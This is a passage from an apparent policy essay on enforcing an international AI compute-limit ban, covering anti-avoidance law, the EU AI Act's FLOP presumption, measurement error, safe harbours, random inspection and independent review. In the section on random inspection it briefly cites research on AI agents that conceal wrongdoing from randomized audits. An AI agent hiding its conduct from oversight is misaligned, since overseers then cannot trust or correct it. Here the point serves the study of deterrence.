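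A broad ban on AI might have the same effect, quickly ending open work by established companies but leaving a smaller group that is harder to watch. It would also lack one advantage of the drug law, because nobody can test an AI system before training it, whereas a laboratory can test whether a powder acts on the nervous system before anyone takes it.

### Tax avoidance

Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988. It lets officials cancel the tax benefit of a transaction that obeys a precise tax rule, if the transaction was designed to obtain that benefit and the result frustrates the purpose of the provision the taxpayer relied on. The taxpayer has to disprove the benefit or the motive, but officials have to establish that the result frustrates the provision's purpose. That requirement protects people with innocent arrangements. The American offence of splitting cash deposits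 has no similar requirement, and it mostly caught people with lawful money.

*Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) concerned a Canadian law that restricts the use of a company's past losses and other deductions once someone acquires control of it, which normally takes more than half the votes. A failing drug company had about C$90 million of unused losses and other deductions, which a profitable business could have used to reduce its tax. An investment firm, Matco, paid C$3 million for rights that it could convert into 35 percent of the voting shares and all of the non-voting ones, under a contract that tightly restricted what the company could do without Matco's consent. Matco then found the company a new business, which raised C$100 million and used almost C$65 million of the old deductions.

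Matco had stayed well under the voting threshold, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the arrangement seven to one. The majority held that Matco had achieved the functional equivalent of control. Justice Suzanne Côté dissented, arguing that Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test and that the majority was replacing it with an uncertain one. Tax advisers made similar complaints. After the decision, a company could no longer be sure that 35 percent was safe, and the Court didn't name a percentage that would be.

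The Canadian rule carried no penalty for most of its history, so a taxpayer whose scheme failed lost little more than the tax benefit it had sought. A scheme that costs C$1 million to set up and saves C$10 million if it works was therefore worth trying unless the chance of officials defeating it exceeded 90 percent. In 2024 Parliament made the rule easier to apply and added a penalty of a quarter of the tax benefit, which lowers that figure to 72 percent. Taxpayers can avoid the penalty by disclosing the transaction. An AI treaty could include a similar exemption to give a laboratory unsure about a new training method a reason to consult the authority.

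Courts applying such a rule to a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to decide what the limit is for. If it is meant to restrict computation, a developer that finds a better algorithm has done nothing wrong. If it is meant to keep AI below a certain level of ability, nearly every improvement in efficiency frustrates that purpose. Canadian judges can look for the answer in decades of legislation, but an AI authority would need to find it in the treaty.

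### The compute presumption in the EU AI Act

Under the standard in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials are to evaluate with suitable technical tools. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, so it determines which side has to make the argument.

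Above the threshold, a developer that wants an exemption must show that its model's particular characteristics justify one, and the Commission decides whether the evidence is strong enough, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). Below it, the Commission must make the case for designating a model, which it can do on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, such designation is meant for models with capabilities or an impact "equivalent to those captured by the set threshold". The criteria for designation include a model's size, training data, test results and number of users.

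The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure and the criteria for designation, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer that disputes a designation must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then give new reasons. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, anyone could by then train an equally capable model with about 40 percent less compute, though the original designation could still be right.

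The Commission doesn't appear to have publicly designated a model below the threshold, accepted a developer's rebuttal or changed the threshold itself yet. It has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and may now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that incidents at AI laboratories had brought the first test of enforcement. That test presumably concerns the duties of developers already covered, so it may reveal little about how the Commission would treat a model below the threshold.

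Designating models individually takes expert staff, and the evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the office also depends on definitions that developers partly wrote, including what counts as safe and when to stop testing. The 10^25 FLOP presumption is less exposed to this problem than the rest of the law because a developer can't redefine the number. But a developer can choose how to estimate its compute. Commission guidelines from 2025 accept errors of up to 30 percent, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25.

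If a ban treated its compute limit as a presumption, the authority could stop a run below the limit by proving that it was dangerous, which would address the case of the developer at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer above the limit could also try to prove that its run was harmless. This would be risky, because large companies would have a strong incentive to produce persuasive evidence, and the authority might have to judge that evidence before the system existed.

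### Whether to begin with principles or rules

Drafters also have to decide whether to write the broad principles or the exact rules first. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) advises policymakers to begin with principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", although some requirements could be rules from the start. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers comply, and governments would quickly build their own expertise. The law would probably become more specific as people learned which safety practices work.

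This advice rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a regime with more rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. Three of them hold at least as well for a global authority: the risks are still poorly understood and changing fast, many safety practices are new, and developers' incentives differ from the public's. The incentives of governments racing each other may be even worse. A fourth assumption, that regulators have limited expertise and information, fits the 36-person unit in Brussels and would probably fit a new international body.

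The other three assumptions look weaker. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, which matters less to an authority whose main task is to prevent a kind of development. They also assume that regulators are better at assessing what a company does than at writing detailed rules. That may be true of a national agency, but an international one would have to make each assessment acceptable to rival governments. Finally, they assume that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. A company with a large legal department probably can, but the uncertainty is more dangerous for a small country that might lose its data centres to an airstrike.

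The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends nearly the opposite order for American regulation. Regulation would start with simple limits, such as a temporary pause or a requirement that companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers, and move towards a limit on risk itself, perhaps a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. The paper describes a risk limit as the ideal system if done well, but warns that governments could more easily use it against a company they disliked, whereas a compute limit applies to every company equally.

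Each order makes sense for the task its group had in mind. Detailed safety rules written too early may require the wrong practices, but a regulator who only limits the amount of development doesn't need to know which practices are right and can accept stopping some harmless work. A global ban is closer to such a limit, so the order the AI Futures Project recommends seems to fit it better, although a vague clause may still be needed from the start to cover better algorithms.

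### Measurement error and monitored bands

An authority can ban development above a threshold and allow it only with monitoring in a band just below, as MIRI's draft does between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. How wide the band needs to be depends partly on how accurately inspectors can measure compute.

One of the few estimates of that accuracy comes from the AI Futures Project's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they advance AI capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. They argue that the basic method would fail against companies determined to cheat, but even then extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

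The 6 percent is an estimate of how wrong an audited account of a company's compute could be. Dean and Larsen based it on reasoning about possible attacks and defences, not on error rates from real audits. It doesn't measure the size of a training run or the danger of the finished model. Since the disclosures divide up all of a company's compute, the figure most naturally means six percentage points of that total.

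In a blog version of the same proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's compute. A company measured at 15 percent might then really be at 21 percent, which is 40 percent over the cap. To be sure that no company exceeded the cap, the authority would have to investigate every company measured above 9 percent. If errors could go in either direction, it would have to wait for a measurement above 21 percent to be sure of never punishing an innocent company. Measurements between 9 and 21 percent would therefore be inconclusive, a range of 12 percentage points for a cap of 15 percent.

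Deliberate cheating makes the measurement error one-sided, because a company would hide capabilities research and never exaggerate it. A measurement above 15 percent would then be good evidence of a breach, and only measurements between 9 and 15 percent would remain in doubt. The authority could treat anything below 9 percent as safe and demand fuller access for anything higher.

An error that is tolerable for slowing companies down could be far too large for enforcing a ban on individual runs. If a company has a million H100s, a 6 percent error is 60,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 hours at 40 percent of their maximum speed. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that auditors have to verify both that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims and that no other compute exists. A compute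 ban would require much stronger verification of both than a cap on a company's research would.

For a single declared run, the 30 percent tolerance in the EU guidelines gives a more useful band. A developer that reported 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP could have used 10^24, and one that reported as much as 1.4 × 10^24 might have used less than 10^24. MIRI's band covers a hundredfold range, far more than measurement error requires. The extra width makes sense as protection against better algorithms, because a hundredfold range equals about four years of progress if algorithms improve threefold each year.

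A monitored band makes the limit less abrupt and lets inspectors see a project before it becomes illegal. But it gives them more discretion, because they must decide what to approve inside the band. Developers who dislike monitoring will keep their projects just below the band, as the Spanish firms stayed just below the special tax unit's threshold.

### Several measures, safe harbours and scheduled revision

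A proxy is easier to game when it is the only measure. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, recommends using several measures that constrain each other. It warns against combining them into a single score, where an improvement on one dimension can hide a decline on another.

The effect of combining measures depends on how the law joins them. Suppose three tests each miss 20 percent of dangerous runs and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated. If failing any one test is enough to stop a run, the authority misses less than 1 percent of dangerous runs but stops 14 percent of harmless ones. If a run has to fail all three, the authority stops almost no harmless runs but misses 49 percent of dangerous ones. The American chip limits of 2022 covered only chips that met both of two conditions, so Nvidia could escape them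 by changing only the interconnect. Real tests would also miss some of the same dangerous runs, so adding more tests would help less than this calculation suggests.

Safe harbours protect harmless developers from a broad ban. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) start from the simplest definition, which restricts everything an AI company does, and then add exceptions such as narrow safety work. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they want a definition that still holds when companies redescribe what they are doing. A researcher whose work clearly fits an exception has little to fear, but evaders can make their projects look exempt. A safe harbour can also become the only test anyone applies, as happened with the 3 percent rule that Enron used.

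The AI Futures Project proposes a way to police one such exception. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of any work they classify as safety research. A company could still use the exception for capabilities research, but it would pay for the computation and share the benefit with its competitors. This rule would work better among commercial rivals than under a global ban, because publishing a dangerous algorithm would give it to everyone.

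Scheduled revision keeps a number from going out of date. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends that every evaluation framework lapse unless someone confirms it still works. This would be dangerous for a ban, because a government that wanted to escape the limit could block its renewal. A safer default would tighten the limit unless members voted to keep it. But if a limit of 10^24 FLOP fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP after four years, low enough to affect university departments. A published schedule would also encourage developers to rush training runs before each reduction, much as the American government feared that Chinese buyers would stockpile chips.

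### Random inspection, published reasons and independent review

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors choose many of the industrial plants they visit by a weighted random draw, so plants can't predict visits and governments can't easily complain of being singled out. Dean and Larsen suggest a similar check for AI, in which companies would describe about 30 projects drawn at random from those they classify as harmless, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If 5 percent of the computation in that category belonged to forbidden work, 30 draws would include some of it 79 percent of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise it. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) finds that even rare audits can deter cheating if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and nobody can learn the draw in advance. The drawback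 of random selection is that inspectors visit some places they have no reason to suspect. The regulator in Gujarat did much better by choosing its targets.

Publishing the reasons for each decision eases the fear of arbitrary punishment and helps other developers understand what a vague clause covers. In Britain, an independent panel publishes opinions on whether tax arrangements were reasonable, without naming the taxpayers. Omitting names would do little to hide large AI developers because there are so few of them, and a detailed account of why a training run was dangerous could teach others how to repeat it. The authority might publish its conclusion and the legal test it applied, and show the technical evidence only to inspectors from several member countries.

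Independent review is valuable only if the reviewers have enough information to disagree with the authority and are free to do so. Under procedural rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission must tell an AI developer its preliminary findings and let the company respond before fining it. The company can then appeal to the EU's court. A worldwide ban could give a similar role to a standing panel whose members neither founding power can remove. A training run might finish during the appeal, so the authority would need the power to pause the run while the panel considered it. A developer that won its appeal would still lose weeks of work because of the pause.

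Auditors' independence can be doubtful too. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used $400,000 of AI processing paid for by OpenAI, the company under investigation. California's legislature has passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from short reviews of particular systems to continuous checks meant to withstand deception. A treaty between rivals would need something close to the highest level. Auditors with that much access would see valuable trade secrets, and each government would worry about which other governments they worked for.
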